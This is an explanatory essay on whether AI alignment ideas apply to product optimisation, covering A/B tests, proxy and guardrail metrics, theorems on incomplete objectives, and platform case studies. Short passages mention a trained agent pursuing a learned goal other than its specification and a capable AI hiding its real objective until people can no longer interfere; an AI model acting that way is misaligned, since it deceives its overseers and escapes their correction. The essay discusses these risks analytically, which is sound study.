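# Do lessons from AI alignment apply to ordinary product optimisation?

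## Product experiments and the alignment problem

Product optimisation is the practice of improving a website, an app or a feed by trying changes on its users and keeping those that raise a chosen measure. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The two developed mostly separately, but they share a problem. In both, someone sets a measurable objective, a powerful process optimises for it, and the result can differ from what anybody wanted. Alignment researchers have developed many concepts for describing this problem. It is an open question how useful those concepts are to someone who runs a shopping site or a video app, and whether AI researchers can learn anything from such companies' long experience. The answers depend largely on how alike the two processes are, and few people outside the industry have seen how a company decides to change a product.

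### From idea to launch

The basic tool is the A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares a metric between them. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the change. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, divides the work into design (the hypothesis, users, duration and metrics), execution on the live system, and evaluation, typically with a statistical test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months.

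Take a change to the rule that decides when an app sends its notifications. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TIM*, worked on this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Users miss badly timed notifications, and a burst of them may annoy people into switching notifications off. The new rule splits the day into slots, predicts how likely a given user is to click in each slot, and shares out that user's daily quota in proportion:

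$$n_i = q\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $q$ is the quota, $p_i$ the predicted click rate in slot $i$, and $n_i$ the number of notifications the app sends in that slot. A user with a quota of six and predicted click rates of 1%, 2% and 3% in three slots would get one, two and three notifications.

Yang and colleagues then split users at random into three groups. One received notifications evenly through the day, one at times that suited users overall, and one according to the new model. The same algorithm set the quotas for all three. Compared with even spacing, the new model raised the click rate by 1.2% and the number of daily active users by 0.1%. *HGenPush* (2026), a paper on a later version of Kuaishou's notification system, reports that the system serves over 400 million active users, so 0.1% is some 400,000 people. Watch time rose by 0.066% with a p-value of 0.11, so luck alone would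 produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The share of users who switched notifications off rose by 0.448%, with a p-value of 0.47, and the team counted this as neutral.

In many companies, the reasoning behind a launch decision varies from team to team, but Spotify has a standard rule, which *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes. For a change to launch, at least one success metric must improve, and the measures chosen as guardrail metrics must not get worse. The rule also requires checking all of these metrics, and others such as crashes, for significant deterioration, and checking that the experiment itself was sound, for instance that each group received its planned share of users. In the paper's example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail,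 so that music does not gain simply by taking listeners from podcasts.

To pass Spotify's guardrail test, the team has to show that any loss is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand, not just fail to find a loss. Kuaishou's "neutral" switch-off rate meets only the weaker standard of no detected loss. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, the published p-value implies that the data don't rule out an increase in that rate of up to about 1.7%, though an increase of that size might be tolerable.

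Sigerson and colleagues found agreement that estimated effects are one input to a decision among several, alongside judgments of costs and benefits that no aggregate metric captures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how a team chose between AI models for a programming assistant using tests that lasted five to fourteen days. The team considered each result alongside its target, a full scorecard of guardrails, and qualitative testing.

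Launches usually happen in stages. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, described how LinkedIn engineers released a new feature first to a small percentage of users to limit the damage if something was broken, then to half of all users to measure the effect, and then to everyone. Half is the best share for measuring because the variance of the comparison is proportional to $1/(s(1-s))$, where $s$ is the share of users with the new version. This equals 4 at one half and about 21 at 5%, so a long wait at a small share adds little precision. A typical LinkedIn feature at the time went through four steps of about six days each. Software can supervise the early steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) evaluates schedules such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, with an hourly check that reverses the rollout if a metric significantly worsens. Some teams also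 keep a small group, perhaps 5% of users, on the old version for a month or more to see whether the gain lasts.

### North stars and proxies

Companies usually care less about next week's click rate than about their north star metric, the long-term measure they treat as success, such as retention or yearly revenue. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) explains that teams use north star metrics to agree on priorities, judge progress and decide on launches. But these metrics are often too insensitive to show a clear result in an experiment.

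*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes a company whose north star metric was mostly noise. The metric was profit during an experiment and the four weeks after it. Across the company's archive of 262 experiments, only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on profit reflected real differences between experiments. This share, called the metric's reliability, was 0.104, the lowest of the 70 metrics in the archive. The median of the other 69 was 0.759. The paper makes no claim about other companies' north stars, which may be less noisy.

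Teams therefore use a proxy metric, which is easier or quicker to measure than the goal. In Sigerson and colleagues' standard example, a company changes a ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily users in six months, but has only seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits. A good proxy responds quickly and predicts the north star metric. A team need not rely on the proxy alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weighted mix of the two, with more weight on the proxy when past experiments show that real effects on the proxy follow those on the north star.

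Experts at the workshop mostly thought that short tests get the direction right. They cited 200 tests at Netflix, where the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. But two months is still a short time for a company that plans by the year, and effects can reverse later. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. A team that judged the change by time spent in a two-week test would probably have rejected it. The participants regarded such reversals as rare, and suspected that the literature overstates them because they make better stories.

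### Two optimisers

People often say that a platform "maximises clicks", and this runs together two processes that work in quite different ways.

One is the ranking model. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as a social media feed, and at its centre is a model that learns from past behaviour to predict engagement: observable user activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. For notifications the prediction may be as simple as how likely you are to click, one of those listed in Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. A feed usually combines several predictions,

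$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$ (like, reply, share) on this item and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. Twitter published a formula of this form, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, and the documentation that xAI released for the feed on X, Twitter's successor, describes the same structure. Training adjusts the model until its predictions improve, and the highest scores go to the top. No employee picks the post that a particular person sees.

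The company is the other optimiser. Its staff choose the weights $w_k$, decide which actions the model should predict, redesign the screen around it, and keep the versions that do well in experiments. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something, and only the last belongs to the ranking software.

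| Objective | What it is for | Typical metrics | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue | Company |
| Holdback | Team goals over 6–12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users | Company |
| Launch | Deciding whether to ship, after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks or items seen | Company |
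| Value function | Ordering the items on the screen | Predicted probability of a click | Ranking model |

Kuaishou's later notification system contains both optimisers. Its engineers found that a model trained only on clicks recommended clickbait, so they added a reward signal, a score based on what users did after clicking, and trained the model to raise it. A video earned two points if the user properly watched it and one for a like or a share. It lost two if the user quickly gave up on it, five for a dislike and ten for a report. The model, rather than the engineers, then chose which videos to recommend. Separately, the engineers ran A/B tests on the finished system and reported 0.181% more daily active users, a measure they had not used to train the model.

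In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) list the stages at which designers can intervene. Designers can change what the model learns to increase during training, what the company selects for at launch, or the output itself at serving. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes an intervention at serving, a penalty on repetitive notifications. A change at one stage does not necessarily affect the others. When Facebook turned towards "meaningful social interactions" around 2018, it changed both the product teams' goal and the ranking algorithm's objective. On Instagram, Meta (2022) stopped targeting notifications by predicted click rate and instead used the difference that sending one would make. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

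The company's work on a product can be automated, as well as the ranking. At Kuaishou, AI agents now do a good part of that work. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose changes, write the code and run the A/B tests, subject to human review and guardrails that can veto a launch. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. Like a product team, these agents select among versions by experiment, which differs from training a model on a reward signal.

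### The alignment problem

The alignment problem has the same structure. Someone gives a system a stated objective, called a specification, which may differ from what that person wants. A process optimises the specification, and the result can be something the person does not want. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what the people it should serve want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The person who asks for the coffee does not mean "at all costs", but leaves that limit out of the request.

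Researchers call the person or group whose goals a system or agent is supposed to serve its principal. For recommender systems, Stray and colleagues include users, designers and society as a whole, who can easily want different things. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three meanings of "alignment": that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a highly capable future system does not pursue undesirable aims of its own and take control. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished is aligned in the first sense but may be misaligned in the second.

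The gap can also arise in different ways. Sometimes the objective is badly stated, and the system optimises it as written. Kuaishou's clickbait arose this way, because clicks were the wrong objective. In other cases the stated objective may be good, but the system acquires a different one in training. For example, suppose a game-playing program is trained to collect a coin, and the coin lies at the far right of every training level. The program may learn to run right instead, and it will then run past the coin if the coin is moved, even though the specification was sound. Jha and colleagues describe the worst version of this worry, in which a very capable system has a reason to hide its real objective until people can no longer interfere.

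A team can correct a badly stated objective by stating a better one, but this may not correct a goal that the system has learned on its own. The notification cases can be explained without such a learned goal. Any lessons that product optimisation and alignment have for each other are therefore probably mainly about badly stated objectives.

### When a lesson carries over

Writers have drawn lessons in both directions between AI alignment and product design. Stray and colleagues proposed that recommender designers borrow methods from alignment for learning what people value, and other writers have turned ideas from machine learning into advice for managers. In the other direction, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, who were part of Stray's group, have argued that work on recommenders could help with aligning more capable AI. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right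 Metrics* similarly argues that fixing today's products is worthwhile in itself and may give insight into the general problem. But it also calls the product problem much easier, because designers can watch how existing systems behave and correct them. That difference is a reason for caution about the insight, since the hardest part of the AI problem may be the part that designers can't observe in advance.

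Almost any missed target can be described as misalignment, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that a lesson carries over. A lesson carries over if the same mechanism is present in the new setting, if it helps product teams predict something they would otherwise miss, and if its remedy works there. For lessons from products to AI, the second condition applies to AI researchers instead of product teams.

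Clickbait is a fair test of whether lessons from AI alignment apply to product optimisation. It clearly shows the mechanism that alignment research describes, since a model rewarded for clicks promoted items that people clicked on and then found disappointing. The alignment lesson is much less useful as a prediction, because product teams had found the problem by themselves. Stray and colleagues call clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of recommender misalignment, and Yahoo and Facebook were already using the time people spent on a page as a ranking signal in 2014.

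The remedy is harder to judge. Kuaishou's engineers first tried giving more weight to videos that people watched for longer, but this made the model worse at its main task. The item it should have found appeared among its top 100 candidates 34% of the time, down from 40%. Applying the table of points with a reinforcement learning method avoided nearly all of that loss. In an A/B test, it raised likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.57%, which the engineers interpreted as a sign of greater satisfaction. But likes and shares both earn points in the table, so the model had learned to produce more of what it was rewarded for. Finding out whether users were any happier would require a measure that isn't in the table.

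## What a metric leaves out

Adding a measure of happiness to Kuaishou's table of points would still leave gaps, because nobody can write down everything they care about. Lawyers and economists encountered this problem in contracts decades before AI researchers encountered it in reward signals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects the two cases.

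When a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, neither side means the agreement to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such conditions out of contracts because they didn't think of them, because drafting takes effort, or because no court could check them. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately and plan to renegotiate once they know more. A product team may leave things out of a metric for the same reasons. It may never have thought about users' sleep, it may have no way to measure whether anyone learned something, and it may expect to revise the metric next year. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

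Setting a target can worsen results on the goals it leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of a teacher who, when paid according to test scores, spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Their analysis implies that it can be better to weaken the incentive on the measurable task, so the same teacher might teach better on a fixed salary.

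### A model of neglect

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm an incomplete objective can do. The model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The person gives a machine the job of improving the world, using a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model has only one person, so the question of whose interests count doesn't arise.

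Theorem 1 says that if the machine settles at some state $s^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor:

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k$$

To see why, suppose one of the missing attributes were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising. It would lower the missing attribute because the resources are useful elsewhere, without needing any hostility towards it.

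Being at the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome is as bad as you like. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the states that are affordable and at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than $u$. Then for any incomplete proxy and any attribute $k$ that it omits, there is a threshold $B$ such that, if $b_k < B$, complete optimisation pushes utility down to $u$ or below. Conversely, without compactness, some incomplete proxies avoid this result. The proof takes the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which compactness guarantees to exist. If $b_k$ is low enough, the machine can achieve a higher proxy score by reducing attribute $k$ a little further.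 Every state with a higher score is unacceptable, so complete optimisation ends in an unacceptable state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The company's proxy covers only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity takes effort to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The feed begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being start high. Suppose the four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, and no attribute can fall below zero.

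| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table, while utility rises and then falls. Utility eventually falls because each further cut in diversity adds less ad revenue. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the resource, enough to lift ad revenue from 1 to about 3.7, whereas cutting it from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which lifts ad revenue from 7 to 7.07.

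Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In this example, the sensitivity for each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for the two attributes in the proxy and about 0.07 for the two outside it, so the incomplete metric rewards improving the attributes the feed lacks. Optimising the metric improves the feed until it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and makes the feed worse after that.

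### Do real companies meet the conditions?

The loss in the table is modest because the floor is at zero. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this a general objection to Theorem 2. In one example, a person values happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, neither can go below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy raises happiness to about 4.25 and leaves no beauty, for a total of 4.25. Someone who began at (3, 3) loses, since their total was 6, but someone who began at (2, 2) gains slightly, even though the optimiser ignored half of what they value. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the total would drop to about −5.7. Whether the result is disastrous therefore depends on how low beauty can fall. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility function with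 a limit to how bad things can get, although metrics can plainly do damage in those cases too.

Companies do have floors on the attributes their metrics leave out. A shop that ignores late deliveries loses customers, and with them the revenue it was trying to raise, so the neglect eventually affects the metric. Laws set other floors. When a Google system tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas, the offence probably harmed the company's standing with consumers, advertisers and employees, though no term in the system's reward covered that harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested including such wider effects on the company in the reward, by analogy with the economists' solution of selling the firm to the agent. A north star metric is probably the closest equivalent in product work. But customers can only enforce a floor if they notice the harm, connect it with the product and have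 an alternative, so they provide little protection against slow effects or for people who don't use the product.

Employees also supply minimum standards that a metric leaves out. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such terms and may knock the vase over. Similarly, a product manager with a click target still knows that some ways of getting clicks would be disgraceful, while a ranking model has only its objective. As AI agents take over the manager's part of the work, companies may have to write down more of these implied terms. *AgentX* describes one such rule at Kuaishou, a whitelist of the settings that its agents may change.

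The model also assumes a binding trade-off, which much ordinary product work doesn't face. Fixing a crash can make a service better in every respect. In the recommender example, a feed at (1, 1, 5, 5) uses only 52 of its 100 units, so ad revenue and engagement quality can both rise to 5 without lowering anything else. Instagram's notifications seem to have had slack of this kind, since Meta cut them substantially without losing engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a review whose contributors include staff of several large platforms, reports that making recommendations more diverse often, but not always, raises engagement. A mature feed probably has less slack, if only because a slot that shows one item can't show another.

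The least realistic assumption is that a company optimises its metric completely. In the table, the proxy can rise from 2 to 14, about 99% of its possible gain, before users are worse off than at the start. The best feed for users comes earlier, about two thirds of the way up, and further gains in the proxy make them worse off than they were at that point. These proportions depend on the shape of the constraint. Still, a company that improves its metric by a fraction of a percent per launch may never get near the range where the harm described by the theorem occurs. Theorem 1 is also a claim about the long run, as Neth notes, and it doesn't specify how fast the neglected attributes decline.

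Companies also change their proxies over time. Facebook replaced its ranking objective around 2018, and *AgentX* describes a target that drifts as business aims, traffic and platform constraints change.

It is therefore not sensible to predict unlimited harm from a shopping site. The argument behind Theorem 1 applies much better, because it doesn't depend on the long run. Wherever a trade-off binds, anyone responsible for a metric can improve it by reducing something the metric omits. If the best possible product contains some of what the metric omits, maximising the metric will miss that product, whether or not there is a floor.

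### Changing the metric in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because in the worst case the machine destroys a great deal of some neglected attribute for a minute gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only as far as a gain in the proxy requires.

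With that assumption, and some smoothness conditions on $U$ and $C$, Theorem 3 applies to a proxy made up of the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, valued as the person would value them if everything else stayed as it is now. It guarantees that, close enough to the current state, every efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. The person can repeat this with a new set of attributes each time, as long as the machine stays in the safe neighbourhood between checks. The guarantee no longer holds when the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the feed example this happens at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is also the best state, but in general it can happen earlier.

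A routine metric review looks a lot like this procedure. A team examines the product, decides what it has been neglecting, and adjusts the target. The theorem is useful mainly for its conditions, which are easy to violate in practice.

The person in the model knows how much each attribute matters at the margin, including attributes outside the current proxy, but a team can't learn this by reviewing its existing dashboards. If no one has measured community well-being, no dashboard will show that it has become what users need most.

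Efficiency is also doubtful. An A/B test on the proxy will normally reject a change that produces no gain, but it will pass one that produces a small gain and a large loss in something it doesn't measure. This is the same behaviour that made the worst case hopeless.

A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year and reviews its metrics every quarter runs about 2,500 experiments between reviews. Most of them change little or never launch, so the product may still change slowly enough for quarterly reviews. But the pace is rising. The AgentX agents ran experiments with eight times the concurrency of a human engineer, and if they speed up the changes but reviews don't become more frequent, the product will move further under each version of the metric. The model's most practical lesson seems to be that a company should time its metric reviews by how much the product has changed rather than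 by a fixed calendar.

### Guardrails

Besides reviews, companies use guardrail metrics, which protect a neglected attribute while the main metric stays the same. In the model, a guardrail raises the minimum allowed for that attribute. If diversity and well-being must both stay at 5 or above, the highest available proxy score is at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is also the best feed of all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine must hold every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, a suitably defined proxy can rise only when utility does. This stricter rule is related to the penalties on side effects that alignment researchers have proposed. However, it can also block useful change. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the feed has no spare resources, so freezing diversity and well-being at 7 would leave the team nothing to improve. Spotify's rule tolerates some loss, which gives teams some room to trade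 one attribute for another.

A guardrail can protect an attribute only if someone has thought of it and found a way to measure it. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the company protects diversity at 5 but never thought of well-being. The proxy's optimum is then about (6.1, 6.1, 5, 0), with a utility of 17.2. That is higher than 14.1, so the guardrail helped, but well-being still goes to zero.

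Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe how that happens inside a company, taking diversity in a news feed as the example:

1. The team researches possible side effects, such as people hardening their views when they meet opposing ones.
2. Human raters judge whether sets of articles offer constructive contributions from several perspectives, and the team trains a model to predict those ratings.
3. The team builds the prediction into the ranking and runs an A/B test.
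4. If engagement or some other metric falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it.
5. After launch, the team sets a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity.

The resulting guardrail is also a proxy. It relies on a model's estimate of how raters would judge diversity, as the team chose to define it. Stray, Halevy and colleagues accept that most metrics are proxies and advise teams to identify and monitor the gaps between those metrics and what they are meant to measure.

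Small losses can add up even when each is within the permitted margin. If ten launches each reduce a protected metric by 0.5%, the total loss is nearly 5%. Each test compares the new version only with the one just before it, so no single test shows the whole decline. Comparing the latest version with a holdback group that received none of the changes would show it.

An alternative is to combine all the goals in one score. Schultzberg and colleagues note that designing such a score usually takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that the result can be hard for experimenters to interpret. *AgentX* describes a mixture used by Kuaishou's agents, in which each line of business has its own guardrails plus a few shared ones, and a lifetime-value score weighs several objectives against one another. Severe deterioration blocks a launch, while moderate deterioration goes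 to human reviewers, who may let the change through if its benefits are large enough. This is meant to avoid rejecting good changes because one noisy metric dipped. But the combined score replaces a fixed limit with a trade-off, so a large enough gain in watch time can offset a loss elsewhere.

A metric that includes everything a person values may still fail if it trades those attributes off at different rates than the person would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such metrics. In one example, an AI agent buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent values both, but with the wrong exchange rate it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

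Their theorem concerns the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the range of possible states is bounded, there is a proxy that increases in every attribute but leads to the worst of these states when optimised without limit. In the feed example, that state puts everything into a single attribute, for a utility of 10, lower than the 14.1 reached when the proxy omits two attributes. Less extreme errors do less harm. For example, optimising a score that gives ad revenue and engagement quality three times the weight of the other two leads to about (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), with a utility of 17.9. Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous proxies exist but don't estimate how likely anyone is to choose one, and a company that notices its customers leaving would presumably change the weights.

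### Values engineering

In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues collected cases of what platforms did when they found that a metric had left something out. To counter clickbait, platforms first measured time spent on a page. Facebook also used the ratio of clicks to shares, and both Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues judge that this worked better than hand-made metrics alone because it used more human feedback and a more flexible model.

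Companies then applied the same method to goals that are harder to define. Twitter tried to measure "healthy" conversation, partly with a model that predicts whether a comment is toxic. Spotify was concerned that a few stars would get most of the listening, so it counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Facebook used "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit proxy for well-being, but when Stray and colleagues wrote, no one had published evidence on whether users' well-being had changed. Without that evidence, the case study shows only that a large company can put a value into its objective, not whether doing so helped.

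Stray and colleagues call the common practice "values engineering". Designers identify a problem, find a way to measure it, usually with a classifier trained on human labels, and adjust the recommender to produce more or less of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this updates the proxy by hand, one attribute at a time.

Repairing a metric works, but designers often act only once a problem is widespread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months or years. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. A repair can also create a new gap. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

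The ideas that Stray and colleagues wanted to borrow from alignment research go in four directions.

- **Better measures of alignment.** Governments already use sets of well-being measures, and researchers could develop standard tests for recommenders in each field.
- **Participation.** Users and other affected people would help design and run the system. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food delivery charity each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models voted on how to trade efficiency against equity. The designers reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the new system fairer.
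- **Interactive learning of values.** The recommender would learn from a continuing exchange with its users. One technique, inverse reward design, treats the metric a designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer meant.
- **Considered judgement.** A service could show people a summary of their past month's use and ask how well it matched their goals, since many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards.

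Participation and considered judgement are the most direct ways to address what a metric leaves out, because they let people name things no one had thought to measure. They also owe the least to AI alignment. Public bodies consulted the people affected by their decisions long before recommender systems existed, and Stray and colleagues cite political philosophy and bioethics in support of considered judgement. Interactive learning is more distinctive to alignment, but it can only pick up values that people's responses reveal.

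The idea that has gone furthest in industry is simply to ask users. Facebook has asked them whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of users see these surveys, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and rank items partly by those predictions. Stray, Halevy and colleagues regard this as a promising way to align recommenders with human values. But the predicted answers are also a proxy, so a company has to keep surveying users to check that the predictions still match what they say.

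## A wrong metric or a conflict of interest

Surveying users improves a product only if the company acts on the answers. A critic could therefore object to the whole comparison with AI alignment, because a feed that harms its users while raising profit may be doing what its owner wants. In that case the problem is a conflict of interest between the company and its users rather than a mistake in the objective, and advice on writing better metrics would not resolve it.

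The objection is right about some harms and wrong about others, because harm can come from any of three gaps.

- The metric can differ from the company's goal. Kuaishou's click-trained model promoted clickbait that the company didn't want.
- The company's goal can differ from its users' interests. A subscription that is hard to cancel may be good for revenue and bad for the subscriber.
- Users' interests can differ from everyone else's. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that create congestion in quiet neighbourhoods. The driver and the navigation company may both be content, but the residents are not.

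A better specification closes only the gap between the metric and the company's goal.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a related distinction between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. A metric that doesn't serve the company's goals is a failure of direct alignment. Harm to users and harm to outsiders both come under social alignment, but they are worth separating because users can sometimes avoid the harm by giving up the product, an option outsiders don't have.

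In two of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. The examples differ only in how he reacts when he finds out. In the first, he is dismayed because he never thought about users' political views when he chose the objective. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he does not change course, which is a failure of social alignment.

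In 2020, Facebook tested a change that reduced the reach of posts users considered "bad for the world". According to Gizmodo, a strict version cut the number of sessions and the time people spent on the site, so Facebook rolled out a weaker version that affected those metrics less. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020) quotes an internal memo: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

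Facebook already had a measure of the harm, so a missing metric can't explain the decision. The company weighed the harm against usage and accepted more harm than it had to. But this was not purely a conflict of interest, because fewer sessions may partly mean that some people found the feed less useful, and the company did give up something with the weaker version. People at the company also wanted different things. The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) reports that employees asked to keep a temporary "nicer news feed", and that an executive said there had never been a plan to make it permanent.

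### A perfect measure of profit

Suppose a company wants only long-run profit and can measure exactly how any proposed change would affect profit over the next twenty years. Its metric now matches its goal.

A perfect measure would remove every harm that costs a company more than it realises, including the clickbait that eventually drives people away. Google saw this on a small scale with its search ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* describes how its researchers used short-term metrics to predict "ads blindness", in which people who have met poor ads learn to ignore later ones. As a result, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages and gave ad quality more weight in its auction. It did not need to become more generous to do this, because it had learned that annoying its users was costing it more than it had assumed.

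Other harms would remain because they never reduce profit. Customers still can't punish a company for harm that they don't trace to its product or can't escape, and the resident of the congested street was never a customer. Even customers who leave may do so only after the company has earned more from them than it would have by treating them better. A perfect measure of profit would correctly show no loss from any of these harms. As in the incomplete-metric theorems, optimisation can sacrifice whatever the objective omits, and here the omission is deliberate.

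A perfect measure could even leave users worse off. A company with a crude metric may treat its users better than it needs to because it doesn't know how much they will tolerate. With a perfect measure, it would know, and could treat them only as well as it had to.

People who disagree about which gap matters most also disagree about what to do. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, ask why recommenders aren't already aligned, since companies rarely pass up easy profits. They list three possible reasons: aligned recommenders may have little commercial value, they may be very hard to build, or the solution may be a public good in which companies underinvest. They favour the last two, and expect companies to invest heavily once research shows that aligned recommenders are practical and profitable. If so, the main problem is technical. William S, commenting on the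 essay, suggested that the obstacle might instead be advertising or monopoly, since companies could already train a classifier that lets users turn off inflammatory political news. On that view, founding rival services would do more good than further research.

### Do customers discipline the company?

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender, answered the worry about conflict by arguing that customers keep the company's goal close to their own. He was commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Netflix has a financial incentive to optimise for subscriptions rather than viewing, and he wrote that if people pay for what they want, Netflix ought to be aligned with what they want. He also asked how anyone could judge a recommender's alignment without a way to measure it, and pointed out that people would certainly prefer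 Netflix's suggestions to random ones.

The argument has some force, since a subscriber who feels worse off can cancel and the company will notice. But subscribers decide whether to keep the service as a whole. Someone may keep paying for three good films a month and regret the autoplay that keeps them up on weeknights. As long as the films are worth more to them than the price and the lost sleep, cancelling would be a mistake, and Netflix's revenue would not reflect the regret. Subscriptions therefore give a company a much stronger reason to keep the overall value of its service high than to fix any one feature.

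Advertising weakens the discipline, because advertisers pay and users supply the attention. Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022), in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, observe that a system serving several groups with competing goals cannot fully match the goals of any one of them. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a test in which removing the ranking made the experience worse and earned Facebook more money. Facebook still kept the ranking, presumably because it expected worse long-run results without it. Google's ad reduction fits the same pattern. Users of a free product can still discipline it by ignoring the ads or visiting less.

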